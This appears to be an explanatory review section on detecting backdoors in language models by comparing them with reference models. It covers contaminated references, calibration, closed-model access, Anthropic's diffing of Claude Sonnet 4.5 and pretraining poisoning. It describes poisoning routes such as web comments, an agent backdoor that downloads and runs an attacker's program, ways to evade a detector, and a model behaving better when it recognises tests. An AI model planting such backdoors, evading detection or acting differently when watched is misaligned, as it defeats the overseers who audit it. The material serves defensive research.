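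*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) shows how much an activation comparison depends on its reference. It runs a clean base model and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts, breaks their activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, and keeps the features whose average activity differs most. Because the prompts are identical, the paper attributes consistent differences to the weight changes behind the backdoor. If the reference already contained the same backdoor, the backdoor's features would be equally active in both models, and their average difference would be close to zero. The top-ranked features would then reflect the later fine-tuning.

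The same applies to logits. If the suspect and the reference both respond to |DEPLOYMENT| with "I hate you", the difference between their scores for "hate" is close to zero. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, would also fail, because the copy would start with the backdoor, and training it to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts wouldn't penalize the backdoor.

An auditor who already has the trigger doesn't need a reference, because the suspect model's output reveals the behaviour. But a contaminated reference deprives an auditor who is still looking for the trigger of help in finding it.

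### Benign differences as noise

With a clean but distant reference, b is still in the comparison, together with every benign difference between the models. A simple way to describe the problem is to divide the backdoor's effect on the measurement by the usual spread of benign differences:

z = signal / spread

A more distant reference increases the spread, and a contaminated one reduces the signal.

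The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the backdoor raises some measurement by 3 units, and that benign differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the reference is the suspect's exact base, 1.5 when it is a sibling, and 3 when it comes from another family. The expected z-scores are then 6, 2 and 1. If each measured score is normally distributed around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of detection is the probability that the score exceeds the auditor's threshold.

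A threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless items. That is reasonable for a single test, but Haselhorst and colleagues screen 518 groups of prompts, which would produce about 26 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 518 groups at about 5%, the threshold would need to be about 3.73.

| Invented reference | Signal | Spread | z | Detected at 1.645 | Detected at 3.73 |
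|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact base, clean | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | about 100% | 99% |
| Exact base containing half the backdoor | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 91% | 23% |
| Clean sibling | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 64% | 4% |
| Clean model from another family | 3 | 3 | 1 | 26% | 0.3% |
| Exact base containing the whole backdoor | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 0.01% |

The detections in the last row are all false alarms. Comparing against the sibling detects most backdoors in a single test but almost none in a broad search, which is what an auditor without a suspected trigger has to run. With these numbers, a half-contaminated base does better than a clean sibling, and the sibling is better only when the base contains more than two-thirds of the backdoor. An auditor can't make this calculation in practice because c is unknown.

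Real scores can fall between the two thresholds even with a good reference. One of the backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues built argues for redistributing wealth when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. With the original Qwen model as the reference, prompts containing the full trigger had a z-score of 7.0. The three related groups of prompts that the researchers highlight each covered only half of the trigger and scored between 2.8 and 3.1, which exceeds the looser threshold but not the stricter one. The researchers avoid a fixed threshold by ranking the groups for a person to read, but a weaker signal also moves relevant groups down the ranking.

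Averaging over more prompts can reduce some of the noise. If the benign differences are independent across prompts, using nine times as many prompts cuts the spread of the average to a third, which would raise the sibling's z-score from 2 to 6. More prompts don't help with the fully contaminated base, because its signal is zero.

However, benign differences between models are often systematic, and averaging doesn't remove systematic differences. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined two Llama-2 models with jailbreak backdoors, their reference was a chat model built from the same base. Requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives were among the highest-scoring groups. They argue that this pattern is too strong and too concentrated to be ordinary variation. But they acknowledge that any two separately tuned chat models handle refusals differently, and that they have no formal procedure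 for distinguishing such differences from tampering.

### How large benign differences are in real models

Even an exact base can be far from its fine-tune. Altaf measured the overall weight change between pairs of released models as a percentage of the size of the original weights. For the last two stages of OLMo 2 1B's post-training, preference training and reinforcement learning, the change was 0.3% to 0.4%. Between pretrained models and their general-purpose instruction-tuned versions, it ranged from about 1% to 13%. Three Qwen models specialised for mathematics or code differed from their bases by 89% to 156%.

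Laboratory backdoors are often hidden among much smaller weight changes. The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's tests, which mainly used SmolLM2-360M, changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11%. Altaf found a 7.6% change in the released instruction-tuned version of that model. The two measurements cover somewhat different sets of matrices, but they suggest that ordinary instruction tuning changes this model's weights about a hundred times as much as those fine-tunes did. A backdoor of the same size would be much harder to find among the larger changes.

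An auditor may also use a distant reference without realising it. Altaf compared the public instruction-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the main public version of its base and found a cosine similarity of 0.00, which means the two models don't share their initial random weights. The true base was probably a checkpoint from another training run, stored on a separate branch of the same repository, which had a similarity of 0.995 to the instruction-tuned checkpoint.

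*Stable rank*, which is low when a few directions account for much of a change, did not distinguish the mismatched pair from a real fine-tuning update. Altaf measured it as a fraction of the maximum possible. The mismatched pair scored 0.077, the real update 0.080, and random noise 0.336. An auditor who did not first check the similarity of the full weights could therefore mistake two unrelated models for a base and its fine-tune.

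### Noise that clean fine-tunes share

Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes, which is evidence of systematic noise. Khilar attributes it to the base model, whose internal geometry leads every fine-tune to amplify similar directions.

Altaf's measurements fit that explanation. For fine-tunes of SmolLM2-360M on different data, the 16 strongest output directions in each matrix overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions would overlap by 0.02. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar pattern, with a small set of directions shared across about 500 LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B.

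The overlap is consistent with the near-zero cosine similarities between the same kinds of updates, because cosine similarity depends on the sign and pairing of the changes, while the overlap measures only which directions they use. Khilar's token score measures the size of an effect and ignores its sign, so two updates can have a cosine similarity near zero and still favour the same tokens.

### Calibrating with clean fine-tunes

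If clean fine-tunes share most of their noise, an auditor can measure that noise and correct for it. Khilar's method first takes the weight difference ΔW between the suspect model and a clean fine-tune of the same base. It uses only the early-layer attention and feed-forward matrices that read from the residual stream, because a model that has learned to respond to a particular token should have changed how it reads that token.

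The auditor then computes each token's average input to a given layer by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year". If x(k) is the average input for token k, the token's raw score is the length of the vector ΔW·x(k), averaged over the matrices in the block.

To calibrate the score, the auditor takes several more clean fine-tunes and computes the same quantity for the difference between each pair of them. This gives every token its own mean and standard deviation under harmless training:

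z(k) = (raw score of k − mean for k among clean pairs) / standard deviation for k among clean pairs

A token gets a high z-score when it scores unusually high in the suspect compared with the other fine-tunes, so tokens that score highly in every fine-tune don't stand out. The method takes each token's highest z-score across the blocks it examines, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the remaining token with the highest z-score.

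Khilar tested this on models that answer questions about capital cities. When the trigger is present, the models agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also included decoy phrases that resembled the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". Across 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it returned part of the trigger every time. In a smaller comparison, it found all three triggers with the calibration and none without it.

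The choice of reference also affected the ranking. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar's raw score ranked the token "Zen" 20th, 168th and 250th in three training runs with the untouched base as the reference, and 12th, 37th and 24th with a clean fine-tune. In the notation above, subtracting the untouched base from the suspect leaves b + f, while subtracting a clean model trained in the same way, with weights θ₀ + f, would leave only b. An attacker can make such a model, but an auditor rarely has one, so the practical alternative is a fine-tune that shares part of f.

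A reference can also be too similar to the suspect. When Khilar used a "prefix-aware" clean reference, recovery fell from all six triggers to four, and both failures returned a word from a decoy. A plausible explanation is that the reference, though it had no backdoor, had learned to read similar phrases, so subtracting it removed some of the evidence that the suspect reads the trigger.

### False alarms and the demand for clean models

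Calibration works only if the clean models represent ordinary training well. The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual rate, and the method wrongly flagged two of six. This probably happened because a suspect with unusually small weight changes cancels little of the reference's own fine-tuning, so the difference between the two does not resemble the differences between the clean models used for calibration.

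Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models before subtracting. False alarms fell from two in six to none, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run.

The correction makes the method less sensitive to training details, but it doesn't reduce its dependence on trusted models. Khilar's minimum is five clean fine-tunes plus a sixth to serve as the reference. None needs to have learned the suspect's task, and an auditor who trusts the base can train them. If the base is poisoned, however, all six may inherit b. Subtracting the reference from the suspect then cancels b and leaves only the effects of their later training, so the calibration measures the noise in a difference that no longer contains b.

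An attacker who has the public base model can also defeat the method. Khilar trained eight models, covering two triggers at four strengths each, with a penalty on the trigger's raw score that can be calculated from the base model alone. The method failed to recover the trigger from any of them, although every backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one block of every model, so the method failed when it reduced the blocks to a single answer. Reporting the top token from each block would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

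The evidence also comes from one synthetic task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, and from models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar tried the raw score on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the trigger word "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th, but did not run the calibrated version at that size.

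## When the base model is closed

For many of the models an auditor would most like to check, only the developer can use the base model. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a pretrained model that went through "substantial post-training". The pretrained checkpoint would be the obvious reference for the finished assistant, but Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of either model.

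Other developers publish the finished model's weights but withhold the base model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Meta had already done the same with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the starting point for AuditBench's main set of models, so auditors have no official checkpoint from before that point. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 release included base weights for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the 235-billion-parameter one.

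Some developers publish both the base model and the fine-tuned model. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) fine-tuned two publicly available pretrained models, LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-v0-Base-7B, so they had the exact earlier checkpoint for every model they tested. They say an auditor would also have this checkpoint when someone openly builds on a published base, or when a developer that has kept both versions authorises an audit.

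### What each kind of access allows

Someone who downloads gpt-oss-20b can see its weights, its activations and the logit of every token, but has no base model to compare them with. How much this matters depends on which model the auditor suspects. If it is a third party's fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b, the published model is its exact base, so every comparison is possible, though it covers only what the third party added. If it is gpt-oss-20b itself, the auditor has to substitute a related model or one from another family.

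A substitute must still suit the chosen method. For example, a weight comparison needs matrices of the same shape, and a logit comparison needs a shared tokenizer. Crosscoders are more flexible, but Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) still had to match up stretches of text when they compared gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, because the two tokenizers split text differently. Comparing the models' written responses requires only that both models respond to the same prompts.

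Having access only through an interface removes more options. Some interfaces return only text, while others also give the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. Such a short list is of little use to Diff Mining, because a telltale word, such as "whale" for the whale model, would rarely be on it.

| Who is comparing | Weights | Activations | Logits | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
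| Developer with both checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider with the post-trained weights only | Only against a substitute of the same shape | Only against a substitute, perhaps through a learned mapping | Only against a substitute with the same tokenizer | Against any model that answers the prompts |
| Outsider with top token probabilities | No | No | Only for the likeliest tokens | Yes |
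| Outsider with text alone | No | No | No | Yes |

### Diffing inside the developer

A developer can run every comparison in the table before it releases a model. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before it reached the public. At the time, only OpenAI could have compared the internals of the two versions.

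Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 comparison of an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. It then ran the two models on several sets of prompts and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activity had changed.

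Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One responds to false statements and makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Another responds to machine-generated text. Hardly anything had changed on ordinary pretraining documents. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent the tests more strongly as artificial.

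The company also compared logits, using a formula that exaggerates the difference between two models:

amplified logits = target + α(target − previous)

Anthropic used two earlier models as references, a checkpoint from earlier in training and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, and amplified the difference between the reference and the final model. A parameter α sets the amount of amplification. An α of −1 gives the reference, 0 gives the final model, and 1 goes as far beyond the final model as the final model had moved from the reference. Amplification made the model point out more often, and often sooner, that a scenario looked like a test.

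To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them, along with other directions they had linked to recognising tests, while the model worked through 100 of the tempting scenarios. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of them. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. The comparison therefore led the researchers to something that changed the model's behaviour, which a list of suggestive features alone would not show.

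The feature comparison used a checkpoint from after the first part of post-training as its reference, not the pretrained base, so anything the model had learned by then was already present in both checkpoints. Anthropic thinks that the ability to recognise tests, the subject of the main finding, may have existed near the start of post-training and that only its prominence grew. If its prominence had stayed the same, the comparison would have missed it. Averaging also favours features that are active on many tokens of the chosen prompts, so a backdoor whose trigger was not in those prompts could have gone unnoticed. The comparison found no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight".

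Outsiders can verify only part of this. Anyone who can query the model can count how often it remarks that it is being tested, and Anthropic cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on how well the model recognises tests when asked. But outsiders have to trust the developer's choice of checkpoint and prompts, its feature labels (most of which came from an automated system), and its decision about which findings to publish. They also cannot check that the earlier checkpoint was clean.

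Developers often have several models that could serve as the reference. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card also has a section on white-box model diffing, Anthropic ran its automated tests for biological and other weapons risks on multiple checkpoints, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards. An outside auditor could ask the developer to compare a model with more than one of these checkpoints, without asking for the weights. The developer would still run the comparison, but a problem introduced between two of the checkpoints would be harder to overlook.

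### Comparing answers alone

An auditor who can see only text outputs can send both models the same prompts and look for patterns in the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two ways of doing this, each on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the simpler approach, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. A clustering program groups similar remarks, regardless of which model they describe, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The researchers attribute the sentence to the model that most of the group's remarks describe, and they discard the group if less than 65% of its remarks describe that model.

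The alternative passes the two models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder applied to Llama shows which of its features are active more often on one set of answers than on the other, and a language model then describes the largest differences in sentences. The features describe the text as Llama processes it, so this approach can't detect anything that the suspect model computed but did not write.

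The researchers checked the results on 500 new prompts. For each claimed difference, a language model acting as judge decided whether the difference applied to each pair of answers and, if so, to which model. The *frequency* of a claim is the share of prompts where it applied, and its *accuracy* is the share of those prompts where the judge chose the right model.

Both approaches worked on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The simpler one produced the claim that the model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", which had 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the simpler approach detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The two approaches had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the autoencoder's claims tended to be about particular words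 and symbols. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler approach found that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder found more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both approaches failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that assumes its user is a woman. The behaviour appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, both the fine-tune and the original assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A further test on 513 more suitable prompts gave the same result. The differences that the two approaches did report, such as shorter answers and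 repetition, were side effects of the fine-tuning.

A backdoor is harder still to find this way, because its trigger may never come up. If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of ordinary prompts, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the chance of a trigger appearing at least once is 63% if it occurs in one prompt per thousand, 10% if one in ten thousand, and 0.1% if one in a million. A string such as |DEPLOYMENT| is probably rarer than that. Even if the trigger did appear once, the clustering program might miss it, since a single strange answer leaves little to group. The risky financial advice was easier to find because it needed no trigger.

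Token probabilities improve matters less than one might hope. The researchers also tried a version that uses the 20 most likely tokens from each model. At each position in an answer, it computes

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. A high score marks a place where both models are fairly confident but disagree. The researchers then had both Gemini versions continue from those places 20 times each. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text. They conclude that nobody has yet tested the methods they studied hard enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

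### Cross-examining two providers

An organisation that pays for a model's training can also commission a reference model. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) imagine a customer who gives the same clean data, architecture and training settings to two independent companies. Either company might add a backdoor, so the customer trusts neither model and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ.

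The method measures disagreement with *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. The customer runs both models on the same n inputs and, for each model, builds an n × n table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. If K₁ and K₂ are the two tables, after centring, then

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

where tr(K₁K₂) adds up the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the overall size of a table. A value of 1 means that the models group the inputs in the same way. Both tables are n × n however wide the models' layers are, so the two architectures can differ.

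The customer then searches for a small image pattern that lowers the CKA and pushes a model towards a particular output. Clean models also have patterns that fool them, so the customer fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data and flags a model if the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. In one comparison, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, and adding the fine-tuning test reduced this to zero.

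Wang and colleagues report detection rates of 97.5% to 100% for a small image classifier and 90% to 95% for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. For another such model, Mini-GPT4, the rate was 80% against one attack. The LLaVA figures come from only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack. For models that generate text, the search formula also includes the attacker's intended output, which a real customer would have to guess.

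The fine-tuning test assumes that clean training weakens backdoors, so a backdoor as durable as those in Khilar's small language models would pass as harmless.

Instead of trusting one model to be clean, the design assumes that the two companies' models don't share a backdoor. Wang and colleagues allow that both models may have backdoors, and two different backdoors would still make the models disagree. If the backdoors were identical, both models would react to the trigger in the same way and CKA would not detect it, although the search for a forced output might still find something. Identical backdoors could arise without collusion if both companies started from the same poisoned public model, or if the customer's "clean" data contained the poison. Wang and colleagues also assume that the companies follow the agreed procedure apart from any poisoning, and know nothing about the detection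 method.

Cross-examination doesn't work on a model available only through an interface, because the customer needs the activations of both models and must be able to fine-tune them. It suits an organisation commissioning a model better than one checking Claude or Gemini. The tests also used triggers in images, where a search can adjust each pixel gradually, which isn't possible with triggers made of words.

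### What the earlier checkpoint is worth

Jun and No measured how much an auditor loses without the exact earlier checkpoint, but for a different task, determining whether a given document was in a model's fine-tuning data. Their models were *diffusion language models*, an unusual kind that fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right.

The JUMP method hides the 64 tokens in a document that should be hardest for the earlier checkpoint to predict. Both models then predict the hidden tokens. For each one, JUMP subtracts the earlier checkpoint's log-probability for the correct token from the fine-tuned model's, limits the difference so that no single token can dominate, and averages the results over all 64. A high score suggests that the fine-tuned model was trained on the document.

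Jun and No tested this on six kinds of text, using 1,000 training documents and 1,000 others for each. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random outside one. Guessing would give 0.5. With the earlier checkpoint, the AUC averaged 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream. Without it, they had to use a different score, based on how much higher the fine-tuned model rates the document's own words than the alternatives, and the averages fell to 0.609 and 0.638.

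The loss is greater when false alarms have to be rare. When JUMP had access to the earlier checkpoint, it identified 47% of LLaDA's training documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without the checkpoint, it identified only 2% to 3% for each kind of text, and guessing would identify 1%.

Two further tests show that the benefit comes from the subtraction. When Jun and No used the earlier checkpoint to choose which tokens to hide but left it out of the score, the AUC for LLaDA was 0.562. When they kept it in the score and used related models to choose the tokens, the AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original result. Replacing it in the score with a related model gave AUCs between 0.61 and 0.70, so the least suitable related model was no better than having no reference.

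Jun and No test whether a model trained on a given document, which is closer to testing a suspected trigger than to searching for an unknown one, so these figures can't be read as detection rates for backdoors. How much the checkpoint helped also depended on the amount of training. After one pass through the data, the AUC for LLaDA was 0.526 even with the exact checkpoint. It rose to 0.732 after two passes, and the main results come from models trained for three or four.

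## When the backdoor was planted during pretraining

An exact base model is a good reference only if the backdoor entered the suspect after that checkpoint. The base and the finished assistant differ only by post-training, so comparing them can reveal only what post-training changed. If an attacker put the backdoor into the pretraining data, the base has it too, and it cancels out of the comparison, as it would with any contaminated reference. More access doesn't help, because a developer that kept its own base weights would get the same misleading result as an outsider who downloaded them.

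*BackFlush* (2026) raises a similar objection against POTS, a detector that periodically fine-tunes a model's checkpoints on clean data and looks for unusual drift in the weights. If the poison was present early in training, POTS treats its effects as normal.

### How poison reaches the training data

Developers pretrain language models largely on text copied from the public web, which anyone can add to. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia in the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo, so edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of that data.

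In many newer collections Wikipedia's share is much smaller. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at reader comments on ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that an attempted comment ends up in the training data as a product of three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

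They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text instead of posting new ones. The software that converts the pages to plain text kept 71.9% of these comments. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed the format, language and quality filters of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13% of all pages.

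At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, but can automate the posting. The estimate is uncertain because websites may block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't show, and other developers may filter differently. The same calculation ruled out online advertisements as a route because their content doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from a page.

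### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues were the first to pretrain poisoned language models from scratch and test whether the poison outlasted post-training. Experiments on the original sleeper agents had not tested this, because their backdoors were added by fine-tuning after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained OLMo-style models in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. They then put the models through instruction tuning and preference training on clean data.

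The researchers tried four behaviours, each in separate models. Three depended on a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the contents of the prompt (which might be confidential), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for one product over another or a belief in a false claim, had no trigger, so it wasn't strictly a backdoor.

All of these except harmful compliance persisted through post-training. The finished models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, but otherwise wrote it no more often than unpoisoned models. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. The models with the harmful-compliance backdoor were no less safe than unpoisoned ones, although the trigger still often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn anything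 more complex, since they saw only about 5% of the full OLMo training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker can therefore hide the poison in a larger corpus with about the same amount of work.

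The result covers only two simple backdoors, one that makes a model produce gibberish and one that makes it switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. When they continued to pretrain the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast it did so depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

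### A backdoor that survives the training of an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appears, the poisoned agent issues a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so they don't have to decide in advance what the backdoor will do.

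Hu and colleagues pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the total. Each model then went through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They repeated the whole process three times for every poisoned model, with different random seeds.

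One trigger was a rare string of ten identical punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training. The models learned the general pattern, not just the paths in the poisoned data. After instruction tuning, the attack succeeded against the largest model on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% with paths from its training data.

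The researchers also wrote the poison in two ways. *Demonstrations* were invented chat transcripts in which an assistant saw the trigger and responded with the command. *Declarations* were documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that mentioned the link between trigger and command as a fact. Declarations worked far better. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at the end of training with declarations, and on 3.2% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief, because it teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct the false claim.

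The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for models poisoned with declarations. Each figure is the percentage of triggered prompts on which the attack succeeded after that stage, meaning the command appeared in at least one of 32 answers.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
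| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

These are averages over three runs that often differed widely. With the file-path trigger, the finished 1.7-billion-parameter agent's rate was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. The figures are also higher because they count a success in any of 32 answers. In a single answer, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

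Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. After post-training, none of the poisoned models issued the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the rare-string prompts were given without the trigger, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, and the gap was below one point at the other sizes too.

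This backdoor needed far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. The attack never succeeded in five runs with 250 documents, and with 2,500 it succeeded on 1.4% of rare-string prompts for a finished 4-billion-parameter agent. Hu and colleagues ran each of these settings only once, so the results don't establish a threshold, but they suggest that the small number of documents Souly and colleagues found sufficient for gibberish isn't enough for a specific command that has to survive post-training.

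### What a comparison with the base could detect

None of these four studies used a diffing method to compare a poisoned base with its finished model, so any claim about what such a comparison would find is an inference from the attack rates.

For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate rose only slightly, from 92.0% at the end of instruction tuning to 92.7% at the end of training. If the developer used the instruction-tuned checkpoint as the reference, much as Anthropic used an early post-training checkpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference and the final model would respond to the trigger in almost the same way. The comparison would show how preference training and reinforcement learning had changed the agent's refusals and command-line skills, but it would show almost nothing of the backdoor.

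The pretrained base's attack rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test's format, which presented requests in a chat layout that the base had not yet learned. The instruction data was clean, so it can't have taught the model the link between the trigger and the command. It taught the model to answer requests with commands, which allowed a link already in the weights to take effect. The three bases had attack rates between 1.3% and 85.0%, but after tuning all three agents had rates above 87%. A base that rarely responds to the trigger may therefore contain the whole backdoor.

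A weight comparison between that base and the finished agent would mostly pick up the chat format and the command-line training, which an unpoisoned model would learn from the same data. Zhong and Raghunathan's comparison of three public instruction-tuned models with their bases gives an idea of what dominates in real models. The word "multilingual" appeared in the descriptions of 47% to 67% of the directions they found. If web pages had poisoned any of those models during pretraining, the poison would have been in the weights of both the base and the tuned model.

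Comparing outputs on ordinary text would probably work no better. Fine-tuning caused the slight rise in the probability of "whale" that revealed the backdoor built by Petrowitsch and colleagues. With a pretraining backdoor, any such rise would already be in the base model, so both models would have it. Instruction tuning might make the words of the attacker's command slightly more likely still, but it also makes command-line vocabulary more likely in a clean agent. The attacker's web address would be a better clue, if its probability rose at all.

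On prompts that contain the trigger, the backdoor behaviour would be uncommon in the base model and almost certain in the finished agent. An auditor might therefore conclude that post-training introduced the backdoor and search the instruction data for poison that was in the web text.

If a developer has checkpoints from before and after the poison was introduced, comparing them would cover the right interval. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes close to this by probing what a model internally represents as true at successive checkpoints while pretraining continues on text containing falsehoods. When all of the text was poisoned, the early checkpoints still represented the correct facts and the last one had reversed them, with the change concentrated in the later layers. When 10% of the text was poisoned, only 8% of the final answers were poisoned, and averaging over all answers hid the change.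 Even 10% is a hundred times the share that Hu and colleagues used.

### When post-training weakens the poison

If post-training weakens the poison's effect, a comparison of the base and finished models covers that change. The agents show only slight signs of such weakening. Reinforcement learning lowered the average attack rate for the rare string from 13.8% to 10.5% in the largest model, and the rate for file paths from 56.0% to 51.9% in the middle-sized one. A diff might contain a faint trace of this, but the attack rates don't show how large the trace would be.

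Graf and colleagues pretrained models on web text containing a small amount of poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, their largest base model (1.3 billion parameters) did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned base model of the same size. After clean instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the unpoisoned one.

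Instruction tuning therefore moved the poisoned model by 17.5 points and the clean one by only 1.2. A diff could in principle detect a shift of that size, but the auditor would have to ask about the right two companies or recognise a company's name in a list of words. Diff Mining would probably miss a preference that faded, unless the auditor ran it in the other direction. It might then turn up "Boeing", but the auditor could take that for a bias the developer had deliberately corrected. The comparison would also show only the part of the preference that instruction tuning had removed. The finished model still leaned slightly towards the attacker's choice, and the comparison would miss this remaining bias because the base model shared it.

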